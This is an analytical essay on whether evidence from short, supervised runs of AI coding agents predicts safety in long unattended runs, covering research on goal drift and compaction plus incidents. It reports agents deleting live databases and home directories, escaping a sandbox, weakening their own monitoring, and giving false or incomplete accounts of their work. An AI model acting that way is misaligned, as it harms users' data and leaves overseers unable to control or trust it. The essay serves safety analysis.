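A developer that relies on old evidence after raising an agent's autonomy is making an argument, usually without writing it down:

1. The agent rarely overstepped in the runs on record, which were short and had a person approving its actions.
2. The new runs do not differ from the old ones in any way that affects how much harm occurs.
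3. So the agent will rarely cause harm in the new runs.

In most areas of life, people trust others with long, unsupervised work after seeing them do well on short, supervised work. There is also some reason to expect this to work for AI models, because the model stays the same when its user stops watching. If training taught it to leave other people's files alone, it presumably still tends to do so when unattended.

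But the conclusion is about harm, which depends on more than the model's tendencies. A longer run gives the agent more chances to fail, and the chance of failing at each step may rise as the run goes on. Without supervision, failures that a person would have caught can go on to cause harm. If the developer has switched to a new model since the short runs, the evidence from them is about a different agent.

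### More actions mean more chances to fail

Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every 100,000 actions, and that this rate never changes. The chance of at least one failure in a run of *n* actions is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is about 0.05% (one run in 2,000) for 50 actions and about 9.5% for 10,000 actions. The failure rate per action is the same in both, but a developer who had seen only short runs would have had little reason to expect failures in long ones.

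A run of 10,000 actions is long but plausible. An agent that acts every ten seconds would finish it in about 28 hours, and ten subagents working in parallel would finish it in less than three.

Most agent actions can't do much damage, so *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts only "safety-critical opportunities", the points in a run where the agent could break a safety rule. On Anthropic's public API, about 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible. If that share held for other agents, a 10,000-action run would contain about 80 irreversible actions, and a 50-action run would usually contain none. An agent may therefore pass many short tests without having had a chance to do anything serious.

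The 9.5% calculation treats every action as independent, which is unrealistic because an agent's actions build on one another. Shen and colleagues prove a version that doesn't need this assumption. If the chance of a violation at each opportunity is at least ε, given that none has happened yet, then at most a fraction 1 − ε of the clean runs stay clean at each opportunity. After *n* opportunities, the chance of at least one violation is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over an endless run, a violation becomes certain unless the chance at each opportunity shrinks fast enough. For example, if it started at 1% and halved every time, the total risk would never exceed 2%.

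A developer can use the rule of three to work out how much testing it needs. If an agent completes *n* trials without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, because an agent that failed at that rate would have only about a 5% chance of completing all *n* trials without a failure. To keep the risk of a failure in a 10,000-action run below 1%, the failure rate has to be below about one in a million actions, so the developer needs about 3 million actions without a failure. It could collect them from 60,000 runs of 50 actions or from 300 runs of 10,000.

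Both options take the same number of actions, but the 300 long runs require fewer assumptions. Short runs show only how the agent behaves early, so they predict long runs only if action 9,000 is as safe as action 9. Full-length runs include whatever goes wrong late, and the developer only has to count the runs that failed. The runs still have to resemble real use and be reasonably independent, so 30 attempts at each of ten tasks would be much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of 300 tasks.

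If one run failed, the developer would need about 475 runs instead of 300 to support the same 1% limit. If the log checks caught only half of the failures, 300 apparently clean runs would support a limit of 2%. This testing should still be practical for a large developer, which could run the 300 sessions side by side.

A rate of one failure per 100,000 actions is also optimistic. In the overeagerness tests by Qu and colleagues, the best result for Sonnet 4.6 was an out-of-scope action in 1.1% of short tasks. At that rate, an agent doing 200 such tasks in a row would overstep at least once about 89% of the time. Real work probably contains fewer temptations than those scenarios, and many oversteps are minor, so the 89% figure is not a forecast. But the calculation suggests that a low failure rate in short tests can still mean frequent failures over a long run.

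### Do agents keep to their limits as runs get longer?

So far the failure rate has been constant. In the experiments of 2025 and 2026 it sometimes was, and sometimes rose about tenfold.

Early experiments looked at goal drift, in which an agent gradually moves away from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio to minimise carbon emissions. The agents first had to pursue profit for a set number of steps, as a means to that goal, and then switch back to minimising emissions. All four drifted more when the profit phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

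Arike and colleagues tested whether length itself caused the drift by replacing the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared. They think the agents were mainly copying the pattern of their earlier actions, but call the evidence for this only suggestive. If they are right, what an agent has been doing matters more than how long it has been running. An agent faces a similar switch when it spends hours using broad permissions for a database migration and should then stop using them.

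In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation for 30 steps with messages pressing the agent to abandon its goal. Newer models did much better, and every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift. This supports applying evidence from short runs to longer ones, at least when the agent has a single clear goal. However, when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings. Products that pass work between agents could create similar handovers. Inherited drift varied a lot between environments, and the trading results came from only ten runs per condition.

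A limit such as "don't push" differs from a trading goal because an agent can break the limit and still do its job. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in a scripted debugging session with eight rules, some requiring content and others forbidding it. Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, but over the same turns it included a required incident number every time.

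Three of the four models with detailed records showed this pattern, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rules. All eight rules concerned formatting, and Gamage did not test whether models also forget bans on dangerous actions. People may also care less about bullet points than about deleted files, and training probably reflects that. The pattern still makes long runs harder to monitor, because an agent that keeps performing its required steps can seem to be working properly after it has begun to ignore what it was told not to do.

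Shen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of short and long histories. In one of their 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. After some unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to resume. The versions differed only in the length of the conversation and whether the user repeated the rule. The table shows how often five models completed the task while breaking the rule.

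| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |

A developer that tested GPT-5.5 only on short histories would have estimated a violation rate of 1%, about a twelfth of the rate in long histories. Longer histories did not increase violations when the user repeated the rule, but in an unattended run no user is there to repeat it.

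The long histories were only about 6,000 tokens, roughly the length of a magazine article, so they did not fill the models' context windows. Shen and colleagues built the scenarios around rules that an agent could easily overlook, so 12.4% is a poor estimate for ordinary work, and the change between conditions is more informative than the rate.

### When software deletes the rule

In those tests, the model could still read the rules in the conversation. Compaction, which summarizes the older parts of a long session, can delete such rules.

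Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model did so while the full conversation was available. After the conversation was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule 30% of the time on average, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two others. In 81 compacted sessions that were checked, the agents broke 40% of the rules missing from the summary and none of the rules it kept.

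Compaction raised violations of rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of rules that models already learn in training, such as not sharing a customer's personal data, by only 6. So a test of whether a model refuses obviously dangerous requests could give the same result before and after compaction, even if the agent had lost its user's own rules.

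Chen's very short summaries exaggerate the problem. When the length limit rose from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%. Violations also rose by 50 percentage points when a user had given the rule in conversation, but did not rise when the same rule was in the system message, which contains the operator's instructions and which software normally preserves.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, separated the effect of losing a rule from the effect of having an opportunity to break it. The researchers ran five models through simulated office and server tasks that the agents could always complete safely. When an unauthorised action was available, agents took it in 9.3% of runs with their rules intact and in 55% of runs after the researchers had removed the rules from the compaction summary. Telling the agents that the task was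 urgent made little difference. In four tasks chosen because failures had been common, the violation rate was zero when compaction kept the rules and 87% when it dropped them.

Deference includes asking when unsure, so an agent can fail to defer even after it has lost the rule it was supposed to follow. In one task, agents that had lost the rule requiring approval rolled back a live system every time, when a careful colleague might have checked first. The effect on the user is the same whether the agent or its software is to blame.

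Ying and colleagues removed the rules on purpose, so they could not show how often rules get lost in practice. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, using realistic runs of up to several hours. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.9. Later summaries are based on earlier ones, so a rule that disappears rarely comes back.

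Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules on average, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Salle and colleagues made the software compact earlier than it normally would, so real sessions on models with room for a million tokens would involve fewer compactions.

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost only 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. A description of the product usually survives in the code, while "don't touch the billing folder" may exist only in the conversation. They did not measure whether the agents broke the lost instructions. In the cheating benchmark, agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so lost instructions can't explain why the cheating started.

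Compaction also affects what auto mode's reviewer reads, so the agent and the reviewer could both lose a limit at the same time, even though the user who stated it would still remember it.

Some long runs fail suddenly instead of getting gradually worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear link to how full the model's memory was. They concern competence more than deference, but if agents overstep only in rare runs, a small test could miss that too. If 5% of runs go badly wrong, a developer that tests 20 full-length runs has about a 36% chance of seeing no bad runs.

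### What the approver was catching

A record of supervised use reflects the behavior of both the agent and the approver. If a month in Manual mode produced no incidents, either the agent proposed nothing harmful or someone refused the harmful actions it proposed.

How much harm rises when no one approves an agent's actions depends on how good the approver was. The testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so 86.4% got through. If people this inattentive stopped approving actions and nothing replaced them, harm would rise by about 16% (1 ÷ 0.864). The supervised record would then be close to a record of the agent alone, and applying it to unattended runs would add little error. An approver who refused 90% would let through one dangerous command in ten, so removing them would raise harm tenfold.

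Good supervision therefore makes a clean record less informative about the agent. Suppose a careful team logs 3 million actions without harm. This suggests that harm gets through less than about once in a million actions. But if the team was catching 90% of dangerous attempts, the agent could be making one such attempt every 100,000 actions. Over 10,000 actions without supervision, it would then have the 9.5% chance of failure from the earlier example, even though the record seems to support 1%.

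An automated reviewer changes the calculation because it catches some of what the person used to catch. In the same study, auto mode let through 11% of the commands, while the testers let through 86.4%. Total harm would therefore be higher with auto mode only if there were more than 0.864 ÷ 0.11, or about 7.8, times as many dangerous attempts. The table repeats the calculation for other approvers.

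| Previous approver | Dangerous commands refused | Harm if nobody replaces them | Growth in attempts at which harm under auto mode exceeds the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | Up 5% | 8.6 times |
| Average tester | 13.6% | Up 16% | 7.8 times |
| Tester early in a session | About 17% | Up 20% | 7.5 times |
| Someone three times as careful as the average tester | About 41% | Up 69% | 5.4 times |
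| Careful approver | 90% | 10 times the old level | Already exceeded |

For most users, this is a fairly strong argument for automated review. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. If dangerous attempts grew in proportion to the work, they would be far below 7.8 times the old number.

Longer runs could change that, because the number of dangerous attempts is the number of actions multiplied by the failure rate. A session with four times as many actions and twice the failure rate would contain eight times as many dangerous attempts, just over the threshold. The twelvefold rise in the failure rate that Shen and colleagues found for GPT-5.5 would exceed the threshold without any extra actions, though only for work that depends on a rule stated much earlier.

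The threshold also falls when the reviewer misses more. The 17% miss rate on Anthropic's real overeager actions would lower it to about five times. At the 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous requests, harm would exceed the old level after a rise of only 7%. The reviewer never sees edits inside the project, so harm from those would rise immediately if the user had been refusing any of them. These figures assume that people would refuse only 13.6%, but they may do better on ambiguous requests because they know what they meant.

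A developer can avoid much of this problem by logging every action the agent proposes in supervised sessions, including those the user refused, and judging each against what the user had authorised. This still wouldn't fully reproduce an unattended run, because people influence what the agent proposes next, for example by interrupting to supply missing context. Without those corrections, an agent might follow a mistaken plan much further.

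### When the model changes

Developers replace models every few months, so evidence about safeguards can go out of date along with evidence about the agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to model a typical AI company whose staff use coding agents. One hazard it identified is that safeguards may not match the abilities or autonomy of the model in use.

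A change of model can cause this suddenly. Staff set a monitor's alert thresholds based on the current model's behavior, including which actions are normal for it and which usually mean trouble. The new model behaves differently from the old one as soon as it starts running, and may reach the same forbidden result through commands that the monitor doesn't treat as risky. The monitor isn't broken, but its settings still fit the old model until someone adjusts them. Carlucci and colleagues call this a "model swap discontinuity".

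Late reviews make the gap harder to notice. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI's monitor reviews internal coding sessions about 30 minutes after they end, and that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. By the time of a review, the company may already have merged the agent's code.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe how safeguards can weaken even when the model stays the same. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the amount of agent-written code grows. Each decision may be sensible, but they all weaken the safeguards in the same way, so a mistake that gets past one is more likely to get past the others. A safety test from January could therefore overstate how well the same company is protected in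 June.

Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents and did not confirm that any company has these problems. They also used language models to suggest some of the patterns. Their findings are therefore better treated as a list of things to check. The study covers AI companies' internal use, but its reasoning applies equally to products, where a reviewer or test may also have been tuned to an older model.

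Trajectory Labs ran a prompt-injection test for Anthropic, which notes that the attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, a model not among those tested. The newer models that were tested may well be much harder to attack, but attacks designed for an older model could miss weaknesses that an attacker would look for in the new ones.

Changing a helper model can also affect how often an agent breaks rules. Chen had three models write the summaries for one another's sessions. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of tests when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each combination had only 15 runs, but the gap is large. If a company kept the same agent but switched to a cheaper model for summaries, the agent could break rules much more often than the company's tests had shown.

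### When carrying evidence forward is sound

Old evidence can still be enough when the following conditions hold:

- **The models are the same.** This includes the models that review actions and write summaries. If one has changed, the developer should rerun enough tests to show that the new one is no worse. Carlucci and colleagues suggest a fallback for when safeguards lag behind a model, which is to restrict the model to what the existing safeguards can cover.
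- **The record counts attempts.** A record of harm that got through is also usable if the developer knows roughly how much the approver was catching.
- **There is enough of it.** The number of clean actions has to support an acceptable risk for the new run length, and they have to include opportunities to do something serious.
- **The failure rate doesn't climb.** The developer can show this with full-length runs, or the product can remove the known causes. Chen's software re-inserted the rules after every compaction, at a cost of about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. Shen and colleagues also eliminated them in GPT-5.5 by restoring old rules and checking each action against them. Both tested their fixes on their own benchmarks, so the results may be optimistic.
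- **The agent can reach no more than before.** The feedback that OpenAI cited when it opened Codex cloud to the network fails this condition.

How strictly these conditions apply depends on how much harm a failure could do. If an agent works on a disposable copy of a project, with no passwords or network access, a 9.5% chance of a mistake may be acceptable, and a few dozen short tests could be enough. If it has access to a live customer database, even a 1% chance per run could be far too high.

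The evidence carries over easily when the limit on a run doubles from 50 actions to 100 and nothing else changes. The risk in the earlier example would rise from 0.05% to 0.1%, and the agent would have little room to lose track of its instructions. Switching from Manual mode to overnight runs on a new model with production credentials would fail most of the conditions.

Many real cases are in between. A company might split a night's work into 200 separate sessions of 50 actions, each starting fresh with the full instructions. This would avoid compaction and most of the drift, so short tests would predict each session fairly well. But the agent would still take 10,000 actions a night, and at one failure per 100,000 actions, the company could expect at least one failure on one night in every ten or eleven.

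## What did failures reveal about the conditions that had been tested?

When an agent fails in real use, outsiders can ask what it could do, what its developer had tested, whether the failure happened under conditions the tests hadn't covered, and whether the developer then gathered new evidence. OpenAI has answered most of these questions about a model that its own staff used. Fewer can be answered from public accounts of three failures in ordinary products.

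### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. When OpenAI gave limited access to it internally and monitored its use, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached a limit, such as the edge of a sandbox. The new model often kept trying, and it sometimes got past its limits and acted against its user's instructions. In one case it took an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox, so it would have passed a test that ended after half an hour.

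OpenAI says that earlier models were less persistent and failed to find such weaknesses. Their clean record may therefore have come partly from limited ability. If so, it is weak evidence of how a more capable model would behave. The flaw in the sandbox explains how the new model got out but not why it tried, so the model failed to defer to its restrictions and the safeguard failed too.

OpenAI also found that many of its controls were designed around single actions. In a long run, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A monitor that checks one step at a time could miss this, however careful each check is.

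After these failures OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, after finding that its models got worse at this as runs grew longer.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

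The second change is consistent with the experiments in which agents broke rules more often after long histories. OpenAI says the training kept the model aligned through longer runs, but it gives no measurements.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and that it judged every missed action to be low-severity. It did not publish the number of tasks, the share of actions caught or the number of false alarms. It also warns that the model did not always attempt the same thing in the replay.

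The severity ratings deserve some scepticism. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. In another case, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines without a good reason. OpenAI may have based the low ratings on what happened, but the same behaviour could have caused a more serious incident in a slightly different run. The replay also used known failures, so it provides little evidence about new kinds of failure.

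OpenAI then restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Without knowing how many runs there were or how long they lasted, outsiders can't use this to put an upper limit on the failure rate. OpenAI had also kept adjusting the safeguards to interrupt less often, so the replay results may apply to a stricter version than the one its staff now use.

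Starting with a small group was still a sensible way to find these problems. OpenAI could pause the model quickly, and it added safeguards before restoring access. But the first group's access was based on tests that did not match the length of the model's runs, and some effects spread outside the company. In one case, outsiders had already used the model's work by the time OpenAI withdrew it.

### Tests that came out of the failures

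OpenAI's later releases included more evidence of this kind. When it released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI published a new set of alignment tests, some of which measured whether the agent stayed within its authorised scope. It also simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

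This sample is far larger than the replay's, and it resembles OpenAI's real work more closely than invented scenarios would. But the result only compares two models. Half of a high rate could still be too high for an agent that works overnight, and the flags include only behavior the monitor detected.

OpenAI repeated its tests on the next models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the November 2026 system card, which reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. These omissions matter most in unattended runs, because the agent's report may be all that the user reads.

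Models can also behave differently in real use than in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes a study of models that often reason about how they will be graded. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although one might expect the reverse from a model that behaves well for an examiner. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking them. OpenAI was still working to extend its tests to longer interactions and different products, so the gap that the July failures exposed had not fully closed.

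### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The agent then falsely told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

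The evidence that the agent failed to defer is stronger in the SaaStr case than in the other product cases. SaaStr counted eleven separate warnings in capital letters not to make changes, so a single forgotten message seems an unlikely explanation. Repeating a rule largely prevented violations in the experiments on long histories, but it did not in this case.

It is less clear why the agent did it. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had panicked after its queries came back empty. @IT, a Japanese technology publication, reports instead that the agent had judged that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, especially when the agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

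The agent's disobedience led to data loss because the agent had wide permissions. Replit apps used one database for both testing and live customer data, so the agent could directly access live records while developing the app. SaaStr admits it never suspected this. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce one.

Lemkin also made a mistake by believing the agent about recovery. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a description of Replit's rollback feature that covers database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent. His mistake delayed the recovery but did not cause the deletion, which had already happened.

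Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Replit began to separate development databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation was in beta and would reach all users within weeks. SaaStr welcomed the changes but thought they still didn't enforce a freeze.

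Separate databases are probably the most effective fix, because they protect customers even if the agent ignores its instructions. But an agent that disregards a freeze could still damage whatever else it can reach, such as the code. Separating the databases also doesn't show whether the agent still ignores instructions. In the posts that Fortune and NDTV quote, Masad promised a postmortem, but he cited no earlier test of whether the agent obeyed an order to stop and announced no new one.

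### The Kiro outage

In December 2025 a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs went down for 13 hours in one region. Four people told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*) that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon disputes this account and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It says the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. Gizmodo pointed out that an agent had made this error, though it accepted that a person could have made the same one.

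Both explanations can be true, since the misconfigured role made it possible for the agent to delete the environment and the agent still chose to do it. Nobody has made public whether the engineer agreed to the deletion. If the agent proposed it and the engineer clicked approve, the agent deferred and the human check failed. If the engineer had asked only for a small fix and had turned approval off, the deletion was an overeager action. @IT describes the task as a minor bug fix, which makes an overeager action somewhat more plausible, but not certain.

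Staff told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them and did not require the usual approval from a second person for the changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and added staff training. Peer review reduces the agent's autonomy and is a reasonable response to a permission problem, but Amazon published no test of whether Kiro chooses drastic fixes for small problems.

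Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't check this. Employees described an earlier disruption involving another of Amazon's AI tools, and the company said that disruption had not affected any customer-facing cloud service.

### The deleted home directory

According to Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, a Reddit user reported on 8 December 2025 that Claude Code had erased most of the files on their Mac. In the post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the user said they had asked the agent to clean up packages in an old project. The agent ran a command that deleted three project folders and the user's home directory, which held their documents and saved passwords.

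This looks more like a slip than a decision to go beyond the task. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation, given after it read the log, that the home directory got into the command by accident. The log shows the command, but Claude only inferred that the mistake was accidental. The action still counts as overeager under Qu and colleagues' definition.

The distinction affects which fix would work. An agent that asks whenever it is unsure would not have asked here if it hadn't noticed the error, but a sandbox that limited deletions to the project folder would have saved the documents whatever the reason for the command.

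Nobody has established which permissions the user had set. In the Hacker News thread *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a commenter assumed that the user had switched off all permission prompts, but nothing in the post confirms this. Manual approval was Claude Code's default then, so the user may instead have approved the command without reading all of it, or written a broad allow rule. The account rests on one anonymous post with a plausible log.

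Anthropic's tests of destructive commands came two months later, with Claude Opus 4.6. They are relevant to this failure, but they involved a newer model than the user could have been running, and the results do not separate accidental destructive commands from deliberate ones.

### When agents weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work weakened the internal monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. One of the agents gave its user a false account of what it had done. OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

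Existing safeguards did not stop either run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately. OpenAI already required Auto-review for all internal use of Codex and expected the reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures. It has now given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring.

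OpenAI's April test of Auto-review included synthetic attempts to weaken security. If the agents in October were running in Codex, the reviewer either allowed the harmful steps or never received them because they took place inside the sandbox. Better instructions would help only in the first case, and the second would need a different fix.

OpenAI also identified a gap in how it enforces monitoring of the work its agents launch. It plans to require a safety case for every category of work, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the monitoring is adequate. It also plans to automatically shut down any work that falls short.

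OpenAI cannot yet explain why the agents did this. They may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may tend to avoid it. To find out, it plans to run paired tests, restart agents many times from the same point to see how often they do the same thing, and examine the models' internal activity.

The answer also affects how much to trust OpenAI's other evidence. If the agents simply misread their instructions, clearer rules could solve much of the problem. But if they tend to avoid monitoring, a clean monitoring record is weaker evidence, because the agents can influence it. OpenAI's July statement that it had seen no serious circumvention depended on its ability to see what its agents did.

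| Case | Evidence before the failure | Evidence afterwards | Verdict on the later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Tests that missed the failures | Tests built from the failures; replay results without figures | Partly refreshed |
| Replit | No published test of obeying a freeze found | Changes to permissions and recovery, but no test of the agent | No public evidence found |
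| Kiro | No published test of drastic fixes found | Peer review and training, but no test of the agent | No public evidence found |
| Deleted home directory | System cards focused on reward hacking | Tests of destructive commands on a newer model | Partly refreshed |
| Weakened monitoring at OpenAI | Tests of GPT-6 Astra's respect for its scope | Related tests on GPT-6.2; OpenAI's dedicated tests were still at the planning stage in October | Partly refreshed |

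### How much incidents can show

A single failure proves that the agent can fail in that way under those conditions, but not necessarily that the earlier tests were wrong. By the rule of three, 300 test runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. If customers then start 100,000 similar runs, as many as 1,000 could fail without contradicting the test.

An incident reveals a gap in testing when it happens under conditions the tests didn't cover, or when a test should have caught the failure but didn't. OpenAI's long-running model is a clear example, because OpenAI says its tests missed the behaviour. Replit and Kiro have no published tests to compare with their failures, so those failures show only that outsiders had no evidence to rely on.

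Failure rates also can't be calculated from these incidents, because nobody knows how many similar runs went well or how many failures went unreported. The known incidents are the ones that were publicized. Docker says the home-directory post passed 1,500 upvotes within hours, and news of it reached Japan within about a week. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry on Replit that draws on five reports. A deletion that a user quietly repaired from a backup would probably never appear there.

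Amazon has a fair point, because AI involvement attracts attention. The Financial Times noted that the Kiro disruption was much smaller than a 15-hour outage at Amazon in October 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in automation software. If an engineer had deleted the cost-tracking environment by hand, few newspapers would have covered it. Lists of agent failures therefore can't show whether agents make more mistakes than people.

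Companies also decide what to disclose. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI did not share its July report from its official account because it feared the report would look like self-promotion. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number is an allegation, but it suggests that few cases become widely known. A company that reports its failures openly can look worse than one that says nothing.

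The product failures make a stronger case for limiting what agents can access than for having them ask for approval more often. Claude Code and Kiro both asked for approval by default, and Lemkin was using Replit's agent directly and had repeatedly told it to stop. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, despite its weaknesses, found less serious unrequested harm under automated review than under manual approval.

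Tests built from incidents have a related weakness, because they cover only the failures that someone noticed. OpenAI also uses other AI agents to search for rare failures by changing tasks and environments and watching how a model responds. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress, and OpenAI turns the findings into repeatable tests. The searches can uncover a failure before it affects a customer, but they don't show how often misbehaviour happens in ordinary work because they are designed to provoke it.

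Monitoring real use comes closer to measuring that, but OpenAI acknowledges that rare failures may take a long time to appear and that its monitors may miss some. When a safeguard blocks an action, it also prevents anyone from seeing what the agent would have done next. And because OpenAI's staff do different work from its customers, a lack of failures inside the company may not carry over to customers.

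## Do company frameworks and laws demand new evidence when permissions change?

OpenAI built new tests after its long-running model misbehaved, while Replit and Amazon changed permissions and published no test of the agent. Each company decided this for itself. A rule could require new evidence whenever an agent's autonomy rises, but only if it has the right trigger, the event that obliges the developer to reassess the risks.

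A developer can keep the same model but make auto-approval the default, so that people who never open the settings stop getting permission prompts. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Code in August 2026, with an automated reviewer in place of the person. A rule might not apply to such a change, or it might cover only disasters, which would leave out an agent deleting a user's home directory.

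### Company frameworks

Many leading AI developers have published voluntary policies on the most severe risks of their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies and lists capability thresholds as a shared component. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. Changing an agent's default permissions does not change the model's abilities, so a policy with no other trigger would not apply to that change.

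OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new models and "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model". OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and adding significant new features. A change counts only if it makes OpenAI's existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable".

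Whether a new default meets that condition depends on what the earlier reports relied on. The capability results would still apply, because OpenAI tries to measure the most a model can do, using its strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. Removing permission prompts does not raise that maximum.

The report on safeguards could go out of date more easily. OpenAI requires safeguards for models that reach a "High" level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It may argue that people and AI systems oversee the model's actions, or that restricted permissions prevent harm. If the report relied on users approving each command, making auto-approval the default would undermine it, and OpenAI would have to assess the product again. The report could stand if it relied on OpenAI's own monitoring instead.

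OpenAI also lists "instruction alignment" as a possible safeguard, meaning that the model consistently understands and follows instructions, even vague ones. This is close to deference, but the framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that wipes one customer's database has exceeded its user's authority but caused far less harm than that.

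OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI promises to publish information about major deployments, though it may summarise or redact that information. It does not promise to disclose when it has considered a smaller change and found it insignificant, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI judged that a new default needed no assessment or never considered the question.

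*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, objects that the sections on safeguards don't set a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI plans to set a threshold for how well each safeguard must work, but the framework doesn't specify one. Readers therefore can't use it to judge whether a reviewer that blocks 89% of dangerous commands is good enough.

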